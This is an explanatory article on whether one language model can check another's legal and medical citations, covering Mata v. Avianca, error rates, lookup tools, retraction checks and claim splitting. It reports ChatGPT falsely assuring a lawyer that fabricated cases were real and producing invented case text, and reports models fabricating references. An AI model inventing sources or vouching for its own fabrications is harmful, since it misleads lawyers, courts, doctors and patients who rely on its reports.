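# Can one language model reliably verify another model's citations in high-stakes domains?

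## What a citation claims and what it takes to check it

Citation verification means comparing a reference in a text with the source it points to. Law clerks and journal editors have long done it by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it more urgent because they produce legal briefs and medical answers in which some of the references are false. Researchers and software firms now also use language models to check citations. An attempt to do this in one of the first court cases about false AI citations went badly.

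In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the reply, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it on 1 March 2023. Several of the decisions it relied on did not exist. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". It answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two large commercial legal databases, according to screenshots described in the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

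Schwartz gave the court conflicting accounts of when he asked the model whether *Varghese* was real. In his May 2023 affidavit, he suggested that he had asked before one of his submissions. In his June declaration, he said he had asked after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Judge Castel took the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. His opinion does not support the story that Schwartz checked before filing and got a false reassurance. The timing does not affect the value of the check, however, because the only source for the existence of *Varghese* was the model that had invented it.

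Schwartz also made a better check. He looked for *Varghese* outside ChatGPT and could not find it. This correctly suggested that the case did not exist, but he reasoned that it might be unpublished or hard to access. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The invented text of *Varghese* discussed the point at issue, whether a bankruptcy extends the time limit for suing an airline. Anyone who compared the brief with that text would have found the brief well supported. Comparing a citation with its source is therefore reliable only if the source text comes from a reliable place.

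### Five assertions in one reference

A writer who cites a source for a sentence makes several claims at once, and each can be false while the others are true. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The case is printed in volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, starting at page 762. The number 767 is the pinpoint (lawyers also say pincite), the exact page that the writer relies on. The court and the year follow in brackets. A medical reference gives authors, title, journal and year, and often an identifier such as a DOI or a PubMed number, but seldom a pinpoint.

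The five assertions are these:

1. The source exists. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* does not. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that the decision was not authentic.
2. The reference names the right source. The invented *Varghese* text cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at 516 F.3d 1237. There is a real Supreme Court decision called *Zicherman*, but it sits elsewhere, at 516 U.S. 217, and the Federal Reporter citation belongs to a case about the Miccosukee Tribe. Someone who looks up only the name, or only the number, finds a real case either way.
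3. The page is right. A wrong pinpoint may leave the argument intact, but the reader has to search the whole decision for the passage.
4. The passage supports the claim. *In re Rimstat*, which the *Varghese* text cited on bankruptcy, is a real decision under its correct name and number. It concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. Medical cases can be subtler: *Citation integrity in the AI era*, a proposal for journal editors in gastroenterology, mentions the genuine article that studied a different population or supports only a weaker conclusion.
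5. The source still stands. A higher court may have overruled or vacated the decision, or a journal may have retracted the paper. Castel recalls an earlier case in which a judge admonished a lawyer for not disclosing that an appeals court had vacated the only decision he cited for his argument. Every word of such a citation can match its source.

Published schemes use different categories, which matters when comparing their figures. Liu and colleagues also have five categories, but they split the question of support into altered quotations and misrepresented holdings, and they have no category for decisions that a later court has overturned. *Citation integrity in the AI era* has three layers: existence, correct details and support for the claim. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, add the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's intended use. A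 small study can support the sentence that cites it and still be a poor reason to change a patient's treatment, so passing a citation check does not settle whether the evidence is adequate for that use.

The assertions also differ in what a checker needs. A good index of published sources is often enough to check existence and naming. Checking a pinpoint requires a copy of the text with its official page numbers, checking support requires a person or system to read the passage, and checking standing requires a record of what later happened to the source. Because an index may lack a source that exists, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of model answers in orthodontics, records a reference that its searches did not find as "non-retrievable" rather than fabricated.

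### Names for the errors

The generator is the model that wrote the text and its citations. The verifier is the model, or the chain of models and search tools, that checks them. One model can be both, as ChatGPT was for Schwartz.

A fabricated citation points to a source that does not exist, while a misattributed citation points to a real source that does not support the claim. Both are called unsupported citations. Some defects fit neither category well, such as a citation to the wrong page or paragraph of the right case, a citation to an overruled decision that does contain the quoted words, or a reference whose name and number belong to two different real cases. Studies that report a single rate do not all classify these defects the same way.

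A verifier can go wrong in two directions. It can accept a bad citation, which is a miss, or it can flag a good one, which is a false alarm. The catch rate is the share of bad citations that it flags (papers call this recall or sensitivity), and the false-alarm rate is the share of good citations that it flags. Take an invented brief with ten citations, four bad and six good:

| Citations | Condition | Verdict | Outcome |
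|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | fabricated | flagged | caught |
| 3 | misattributed | flagged | caught |
| 4 | misattributed | accepted | miss |
| 5 | sound | flagged | false alarm |
| 6 to 10 | sound | accepted | correctly passed |

The verifier catches three of the four bad citations, a catch rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the six good ones, a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Many papers report precision, the share of flags that are right, which here is also 75%. Precision changes with the mix of good and bad citations in the test, even if the verifier behaves the same. With sixty good citations instead of six and the same false-alarm rate, the verifier would raise ten false alarms and still make three catches, so precision would fall to 23%.

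A verifier's false-alarm rate can depend heavily on which citations count as bad. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for 300 references on neurocritical care with retrieval switched off. Two experts looked up each reference and judged 85 fabricated, 80 real but wrong in some detail, and 135 accurate. The fabricated references lacked an identifier more often than the rest, so a very crude verifier could flag every reference without one. The paper's percentages imply that this verifier would catch 46 of the 85 fabricated references (54%). Its false-alarm rate would be 26% if every reference that is not fabricated counts as good, and 14% if only the fully accurate ones do.

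### Flagging and certifying

People can use a verifier to flag suspect citations for a person to review. Or they can use it to certify citations, accepting any that pass as sound without opening the source again.

In the invented brief, using the verifier to flag problems sends four citations to a person, who loses a few minutes on the sound one. Using it to certify citations lets the other six through unread, including the misattributed one. The catch rate is the same in both uses, but in the second nobody is left to correct a miss. A tool that catches three bad citations in four is a real help to someone who was going to read everything anyway, but trusting its approval instead of reading is a different use.

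Flagging and certifying are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A clerk who reads only the four flagged citations has in effect certified the other six. *Citation integrity in the AI era* assigns automated tools to sort possible mismatches and leaves human editors to decide whether the source supports the claim. That is flagging, provided that the editors also check some of the citations the tools let through. Certifying also has a legal meaning in American federal courts. Under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies its legal contentions after a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca had signed without reading any of the cases.

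### How many false citations there are

Liu and colleagues at Princeton found more than 1,000 court filings that contain fabricated citations. Their list combines their own searches with other public data, including a database of court decisions about AI-invented material kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), that database held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. Vaquill (2026), a vendor's blog, reported that it had grown to 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American.

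These counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed and fakes that lawyers removed before filing. Charlotin writes, in a note reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that he does not track the wider universe of fake citations. The counts also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings in the same period had AI help and came out clean. Their growth may reflect more use of AI, more vigilant judges, or both. The database has one advantage over most other counts, because Charlotin records misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones. His entry for a British immigration tribunal decision of November 2025 lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones.

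A controlled test avoids the problem of detection. Liu and colleagues took filings in which AI-generated false citations had been found and reconstructed prompts that might have produced them. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up every one in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). At the GPT-5.1 rate, a brief with twenty citations would contain 1.3 false ones on average.

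What the models cite may partly explain this, though the experiment does not establish it. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of over 500 later citations. For GPT-4o, the median fell as low as 105. Newer models also put more citations into each document. Obscure cases can suit an argument better, but they are harder to verify.

The 6.57% figure covers only two of the five assertions. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name and number belonged to different cases. They counted a real, correctly named case as correct even if it didn't support the claim it was cited for, so they call their figure a lower bound. The figure also covers only one company's free chatbot, and the newest model tested dates from late 2025.

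In medicine, the largest count comes from an audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that their automated check of 97.1 million references in open-access papers found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but in one cancer-journal article on a surgical technique, 60% of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, each fitted to the narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

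Language models are not responsible for all of this. The auditors also name paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in journal indexing as possible contributors. Their system had a precision of 91%, so some of the 4,046 may be real publications. The audit's omissions probably matter more. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* notes that the audit covered only references with a PubMed number and excluded the other 23%. Of the fabricated references that Seifi and Seyfi collected, 54% had no identifier. If fabricated references in published papers are similar, the audit missed many of them.

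Seifi and Seyfi found that DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. These rates differ greatly from the audit's because they cover references that models produced from memory, before any author, editor or search tool had reviewed or changed the list, while the audit covers references that reached print. Both studies checked the references but not the sentences that cited them, so a real article on the wrong group of patients would count as a good citation in either one.

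## Checking that the cited source exists and still stands

A program can often determine whether a source exists, and whether the reference names it correctly, without using a language model. It looks up the names and numbers in the reference in records kept by publishers, libraries and courts, then checks whether they match. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that does this offline, in seconds, on an ordinary laptop. This step depends less on a model's judgement than any other in checking a citation. However, models are still used at a few points, and gaps in the records cause much of the difficulty.

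### From the reference to a verdict

The program first parses the reference, splitting it into fields such as title, authors and year for a paper, or names, volume and page for a court decision. Fixed rules can do this for tidy references, but messy ones are harder, so this may be the first step that uses a model. The checker in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to fill in the fields. A parsing mistake, such as putting half the title in the journal field, can make a real paper impossible to find later.

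Next, the program queries one or more databases. Crossref holds the details of works that publishers have registered with a DOI, and PubMed covers biomedical research. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free indexes of research in all fields, and Semantic Scholar lists over two hundred million papers. CourtListener and the commercial legal databases cover court cases. If the reference has an identifier, the program can fetch the record directly. Otherwise, it searches by title and keeps the few closest results as candidates.

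It then scores how well each candidate fits. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, query Crossref and Semantic Scholar and use this formula:

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap of the authors' surnames and *v* the similarity of the journal or venue, each between 0 and 1. The year term *y* is 1 if the years agree, 0.5 if they differ by one, and 0 otherwise. A citation is labeled Existing if its score is at least 0.85, Unresolved if the score is at least 0.60 but below 0.85, and Fabricated if the score is lower or there is no candidate.

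Suppose Adams, Brown and Clark published a paper in 2019, and a model cites it as Adams, Brown and Davis, 2020, with the right title and journal. Two of the three cited surnames match, so *a* is 0.667, and the year is off by one, so *y* is 0.5. The score is 0.60 + 0.133 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.858, and the program labels the reference Existing despite its two errors. If the program instead divides the number of shared surnames by the number of different surnames across both lists (two out of four), *a* falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.825, and the program labels the reference Unresolved. A reference whose only error is a year that is off by a decade scores exactly 0.85, which also passes.

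This leniency is reasonable for checking whether the source exists, since a reader could find the paper from either reference, but less so for checking whether the reference is correct. Because the formula weights the title heavily, a reference can also pass with some mistakes in its author list, the field that models get wrong most often. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open-weight models write computer science references from memory. When they asked for fifteen at a time, no model got the authors right in more than 14% of its references.

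Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of their program's labels by hand and agreed with 75. In 20 of the 25 disagreements, the program had labelled a reference Unresolved and the human check found it to be either fabricated or real. Of the 45 references found to be fabricated, the program had labelled 29 Fabricated, 16 Unresolved and none Existing. Of the 37 found to be real, it had labelled 31 Existing, four Unresolved and two Fabricated.

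The error rates depend on how a user treats references labelled Unresolved. Having a person check every reference not labelled Existing would catch all 45 fabricated references in this sample, with false alarms on six of the 37 real ones (16%). Accepting Unresolved references without a check would miss 16 of the 45 fabricated ones (36%). The first policy is safer but can be a lot of work. The study covered 17,443 references by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, and between 36% and 61% were labelled Unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. The sample of 100 took roughly equal numbers from each label, so its error rates do not carry over to the full set.

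### CiteCheck

A formula treats every one-year difference in publication date alike, though some are mistakes and others arise because a preprint appeared the year before the journal version. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model for this comparison but searches for the paper separately, so the check does not depend on the model's memory of whether the paper exists. The system searches arXiv (a preprint server), Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepts a candidate only if its title is close enough to the cited one. If this search finds no match, GPT-5.4 searches the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the reference with the best candidate and scores their agreement from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore harmless differences such as "et al."

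A reference that scores 7.25 or more is labelled an exact match. One that scores from 1.25 up to 7.25 is labelled a real paper with wrong details, and one that scores lower is labelled a fabrication. The researchers chose these fixed cut-offs using 190 references and excluded those references from the test. References whose identifier leads to a real paper with a different title get a second check. The *Zicherman* citation in *Mata* had a similar error, since its name and number belonged to different cases.

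To build the test, the researchers collected 982 real physics references. They had GPT-4o-mini make small changes to 300 of them and turn another 326 into references to papers that do not exist. The test used 792 of the 982. For comparison, they asked GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same references directly, with and without web search, and with and without 27 solved examples. Claude did best of the three in every setting. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and catch rate for each class.

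| System | Exact | Small alterations | Fabricated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 65.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search | 77.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search and examples | 77.8 | 76.6 | 94.3 | 82.9 |
| CiteCheck | 86.1 | 81.7 | 98.3 | 88.7 |
| CiteCheck without the second look | 84.1 | 75.7 | 93.3 | 84.7 |
| CiteCheck without its web search | 80.1 | 72.7 | 93.3 | 81.7 |

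Access to outside records makes a large difference. Web search alone raised Claude's average by 12.5 points, GPT 5.4's by about 10 and Gemini's by 23. It is less clear how much of CiteCheck's lead comes from querying scholarly registers. Without its web search, CiteCheck scores slightly below Claude with web search and examples, and Khajavi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the effect of register queries from that of web search.

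Small alterations are the hardest class for CiteCheck, and for Claude in every setting. A fabricated reference usually leads to no candidate or to an obviously different paper, but a slightly altered one leads to the right paper, and the verifier has to decide whether the remaining difference matters. In one test item, the only changes were the year (from 2019 to 2020), the last digit of the arXiv number (from 8 to 9) and an added initial, which can vary between correct references. When the researchers tried three different models as CiteCheck's verifier, all of them did very well on fabrications, and most of the variation was in the other two classes, which include small alterations.

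The 98.3 for fabricated references probably overstates how well the method works. One model produced all the errors, and 85% of the original references lead to arXiv, where anyone can look them up. More importantly, the researchers started only from sources they knew were retrievable. They instructed the web-searching models to treat any reference they could not verify as a fabrication. That rule does almost no harm in this test, because the test includes no real sources that a search cannot find.

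### When the register has no entry

Outside such a test, this step goes wrong mainly when a checker treats a missing entry as proof of fabrication. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already verified every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, ranging from a bad DOI to a source that nobody could find.

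| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Catch rate | Sound references flagged (of 71) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% |

Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' problems to mistakes in extracting references from PDF files, sensitivity to formatting, gaps in the databases and limits on database access. They do not say how many false alarms each cause produced. One document supplied 65 of the 104 references, so the ranking of the tools may not hold elsewhere, but every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker, the fast offline tool, searches stored copies of arXiv, DBLP (computer science) and the ACL Anthology (computational linguistics). A lawyer or doctor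 who used it would presumably get many more false alarms than a computer scientist.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of references in several large collections of papers, gets around this problem when estimating totals. Some references had no match in the indexes even before language models came into wide use. Manual checks showed that most of the real works among the unmatched references were non-academic sources or had titles that the parser had garbled. The study treats the rate of unmatched references up to late 2022 as its method's error rate and counts only the excess after that. This gives an estimate for a whole collection, but it doesn't show whether a particular unmatched reference is false, which a journal editor or judge needs to know.

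When the first lookup of a single reference fails, the usual remedy is a second, wider search. Chen and colleagues look up each reference in OpenAlex first. If that lookup finds no match or only a partial one, GPT-5.4-mini searches the web, because the paper may be too new for the index, or the index may list the journal version while the reference gives the preprint. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 final labels. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, queried three registers and then had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of the references that had failed. The model classified eight of them as real, but that figure needs some caution because it relies on a model's verdict.

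A web search finds more sources, but it requires a rule for what counts as evidence that a source exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* accepts a reference if Google Scholar has a matching record or shows consistent evidence of other works citing the same title. The second criterion allows it to accept real but unindexed works, but it could also accept a fabricated reference that several authors have copied from one another.

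The audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* used a stricter design. According to CIDRAP, the system used the PubMed number attached to a reference to fetch records from PubMed and Crossref, then measured how similar they were to the reference. It ran mismatches through a series of filters to remove false alarms, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited works that remained. It classified a mismatched reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and as a reference error if the work existed under a different identifier.

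Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the team used AI to distinguish fabricated references from those with formatting differences, such as informally abbreviated titles. CiteCheck uses its verifier for much the same judgement.

At the audit's precision of 91%, about 360 of the references it flagged as fabricated would be real, or fewer than four false alarms per million references checked. At HalluCiteChecker's 28% false-alarm rate, the audit would have wrongly flagged about 27 million. The team did not measure the catch rate, as Practical Neurology notes, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the audit missed.

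Legal databases also have gaps. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, looked for the decisions in 329 entries of a research dataset and could get the full text from CourtListener for only 239, so a checker that treated every missing case as fabricated would have mislabeled many real ones. Schwartz made the opposite mistake in *Mata* when he explained away his failure to find *Varghese* and treated the case as real. A failed search alone doesn't establish whether a case is real or fabricated, so a verifier should report "not found" as a separate result and leave that judgment to a person.

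### Whether the source still stands

A source's own text cannot show whether it still stands, because that depends on what has happened since its publication. In *Hohn v. United States* (1998), the US Supreme Court overruled its 1945 decision *House v. Mayo*. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gives models the text of *Hohn* and asks which case it overruled. A verifier that has fetched only *House v. Mayo* to check a brief does not have that text, so it can confirm every quotation from the case and still find no sign that it was overruled.

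Retracted research papers present the same difficulty. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's library, describes a small test with a breast cancer paper that its journal retracted in May 2025. The publisher's site and PubMed both marked the retraction clearly. SciSpace, an AI research assistant, offered what appeared to be the original PDF without any notice. When the librarians asked its chat function about a retraction, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." Consensus, a similar product, showed no warning but linked to the publisher's page, which had one. Elicit's summary did not mention the retraction either, although the full text it displayed was marked "RETRACTED" throughout. The test covered only one paper, and the companies may have changed their products since, but SciSpace's reply was accurate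 for a system that has only the stored text to work from.

A model also cannot reliably recall whether a paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%, often on the grounds that the supplied text did not mention a retraction. All three models were wrong about the same 125 articles. Results for ordinary papers would probably be worse, because the articles tested were well known and the journals had retracted them well before the models' training data ended. False claims of retraction were very rare, but only because a verifier like this classifies nearly every article as not retracted.

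To check whether a paper has been retracted, the verifier needs another lookup, in PubMed or in the Retraction Watch Database, a public list of retractions. For court decisions, it needs a citator, which lists the later cases that cite a decision and marks those that treated it negatively. The main American citators are Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. The check matters because higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, according to an estimate cited in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026).

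Citators are less certain than retraction notices, because their editors have to interpret what a later court meant. Paul Hellyer compared the three services on 357 pairs of cases in which at least one had reported negative treatment. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53, according to beSpacific's *Is it a "Good" Case?* Even a correct flag may be irrelevant to the brief, if the later court rejected the decision on a different issue. Vanderbilt University Library says the only way to find out is to read the later cases.

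Deciding whether later courts have undermined a decision takes judgement, and language models do it only moderately well. Demir and Canbaz gave four models the passages in which later courts discussed an earlier decision, using 239 pairs from Hellyer's data. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at sorting them into five broad categories, with 79.1% right, and GPT-5-mini did best on the finer labels that citators use, with 67.7%. Gemini missed 9 of the 30 pairs in which the earlier decision had been overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated, and these are the errors that matter most to a lawyer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a verifier that reads only the cited case would lack the later passages these models were given.

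Adding a register can also make a model less careful. A sound reference looks fabricated if it is missing from a register of papers, and a replaced or retracted source looks sound if the register that should record the change has no entry for it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested the second case with internet standards, which newer documents regularly replace. They gave each model an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. When the models also received a correct register entry, they caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as a lookup with no model would have.

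The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 outdated standards as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of those 24 from the documents alone, but only one with the incomplete register. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the lost detections.

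Warning the models that the register was incomplete helped considerably, raising Gemini to 22, GPT-5.5 to 23 and Claude to 17, though Gemma reached only five. But with the warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again wrongly flagged some standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced (six and eight out of 48, respectively). Nobody has run the same test on retracted papers or overruled cases. Notices are likely to be missing there too, so a verifier that reports "no retraction found" should at least name the register it searched and the date it searched.

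## Splitting the text into claims and finding the passage to check

Once a verifier has confirmed that a source exists and has obtained its text, it needs a statement to check and a passage to check it against. But one sentence in a medical answer may make four or five statements, and the relevant passage may be two lines of a long article. If the verifier chooses the wrong statement or passage, it can reach a wrong verdict even if the model that judges support makes no mistake.

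### Splitting a sentence

Suppose a model writes, "In adults over 75 with atrial fibrillation, drug A at 5 mg twice daily reduced strokes by a third [1] without increasing major bleeding [2]." Source 1 is a trial that gave 5 mg to patients aged 75 or younger and 2.5 mg to older ones, and strokes fell by a third in both groups. Nobody over 75 took 5 mg, so the first citation is misattributed. A doctor who relied on the sentence would give a patient over 75 twice the dose the trial tested in that age group.

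Verification systems usually ask a language model to split such a sentence into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check by themselves. The result depends on how much of the sentence each claim keeps:

| Split | Claim | Source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fine | Drug A reduced strokes by a third. | 1 | Yes |
| Too fine | Patients took 5 mg twice daily. | 1 | Yes, the younger group |
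| Too fine | Patients were over 75. | 1 | Yes, the older group |
| With context | In adults over 75 with atrial fibrillation, 5 mg of drug A twice daily reduced strokes by a third. | 1 | No |
| With context | In adults over 75 with atrial fibrillation, 5 mg of drug A twice daily did not increase major bleeding. | 2 | Yes |

The error is in pairing the dose with the age, and the fine split puts them in separate fragments. All three fragments are true of the trial, so even a verifier that judged support perfectly would accept them.

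Leaving the sentence whole is also risky. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models tended to accept unsplit compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them. But adding too much context to each split claim recreates the compound sentence. *Molecular Facts* (2024) describes this as a tension between keeping a claim minimal and letting it stand alone, because a failed check on a claim with several facts doesn't show which of them is wrong.

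*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. The qualifier "over 75" clearly matters by this test. But a system may find out whether context matters only after checking the claim, so in medical text it seems safer to keep the dose and the population in every claim by default.

### Matching claims with citations

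Each claim also has to stay with its own citation. In the invented sentence, each number directly follows the words it supports, but writers often put a cluster such as [2–5] at the end of a long sentence. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024), life-science students checked 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited articles. The most common defect, found in 417 of the citations (14%), was that it was unclear what the writer was citing the source for. The surrounding text is less of a problem, since the citing sentence made up 90% of the text that the students marked as relevant to the citation.

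When a claim cites several sources, the verifier can judge them together or one at a time. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a system that adds citations to medical answers, does both. It checks whether all the sources together fully support the statement, and whether each source supports at least part of it. Both tests can miss the dosing error. Suppose the introduction to source 2 mentions another trial in which 5 mg did reduce strokes in people over 75. The two sources together then fully support the stroke claim, and source 1 supports part of it, so the bad citation to source 1 passes. The verifier catches the error only if it requires source 1 alone to support the whole claim.

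### Does splitting improve the verdict?

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) report in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that splitting helps under fairly demanding conditions. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had people label each claim and mark the evidence for it. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. They measured its performance by average F1 score, out of 100.

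| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all the evidence | 56.4 |
| Small claims with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Small claims with human labels, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Small claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |
| Small claims with Qwen's labels, each with its own evidence | 59.6 |
| Small claims with Qwen's labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4 |

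Splitting clearly improved the score only with human labels and evidence that people had matched to each small claim, and a deployed verifier has neither. With Qwen's own labels, scores varied by about four points between runs, so the modest lead over the unsplit rumour (59.6 against 56.4) may be chance, but the drop to 43.4 is much too large to be. On a second fact-checking dataset, splitting the claims without matching the evidence lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8. These were rumours and news claims, judged by one fairly small model, so the numbers may not carry over to citations. Even so, they are a reason for a verifier to search the source separately for each claim it splits off.

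The rule for combining the results for individual claims also matters. *DecMetrics* (2025) accepts a statement only if the source supports every atomic claim in it, and this slightly lowered fact-checking performance. The paper attributes the drop to minor, hard-to-verify claims that splitting also produces, which would cause false alarms on sound statements. The best level of detail may depend on the verifier, since *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the effect of splitting differs between verifiers.

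### Finding the passage

A verifier usually searches a long source in four steps:

1. It cuts the text into chunks, which may be sentences, paragraphs or blocks of fixed length. Blocks often overlap a little so that a cut doesn't separate a finding from its conditions.
2. It scores every chunk against the claim. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, rewards shared words and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a model to turn the claim and each chunk into lists of numbers, or vectors, that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings.
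3. A slower model, the reranker, reads the claim together with each of the best candidates and puts them in a new order.
4. The verifier keeps the top few, a number that papers call *k*, and passes them to the model that judges support.

For embeddings, the usual score is the cosine similarity, (**c** · **p**) / (‖**c**‖ ‖**p**‖), where **c** is the claim's vector and **p** is the passage's. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Keyword search finds exact drug names well but can miss a passage that says "cerebral infarction" where the claim says "stroke". Embeddings handle such paraphrases better, but they may barely distinguish 5 mg from 2.5 mg.

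Chunks need context as much as claims do. A search for drug A will not easily find the sentence "It did not differ between the groups." *From Articles to Premises* (2026) used language models to rewrite evidence sentences from a collection of fact-checking articles so that each made sense alone. The share of relevant sentences among the top ten results rose from 21% to 36%.

Even a good search misses much of the evidence when it returns single sentences. Sarol and colleagues used BM25 to select 60 sentences from each cited article and a reranker to order them. The top five contained 28% of the sentences that the annotators had marked as evidence, the top ten 40% and the top twenty 53%. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), which checks citations against paragraphs, reports much better results. The top twenty paragraphs included at least one correct one for 98% of the citations that had any. Paragraphs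 are easier to find than sentences, and finding one correct passage is easier than finding them all. When the system narrowed the list to three paragraphs, they included a correct one only about 86% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much better retrieval would improve verdicts. In the 2024 citation study, a small specialised model gave the correct verdict for 63% of citations when the search had found at least one marked sentence and 51% when it had found none. Giving the model the marked sentences directly raised its overall F1 from 0.59 to 0.73. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which used GPT-5-mini on citations in library science, also names retrieval as the main bottleneck. But in *Peerify* (2026), which checks reviewers' claims about manuscripts, perfect retrieval would add only a point or two on some of the data.

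The kind of claim may explain part of this. Some claims in *Peerify* are about something missing from the manuscript, such as "no ablation is reported" (an ablation is a test that removes one part of a system). No passage in the manuscript states the absence, so retrieving more passages cannot confirm it. Similarly, a verifier would have to read the entire article to confirm that a trial did not measure quality of life.

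### Five sentences against the whole article

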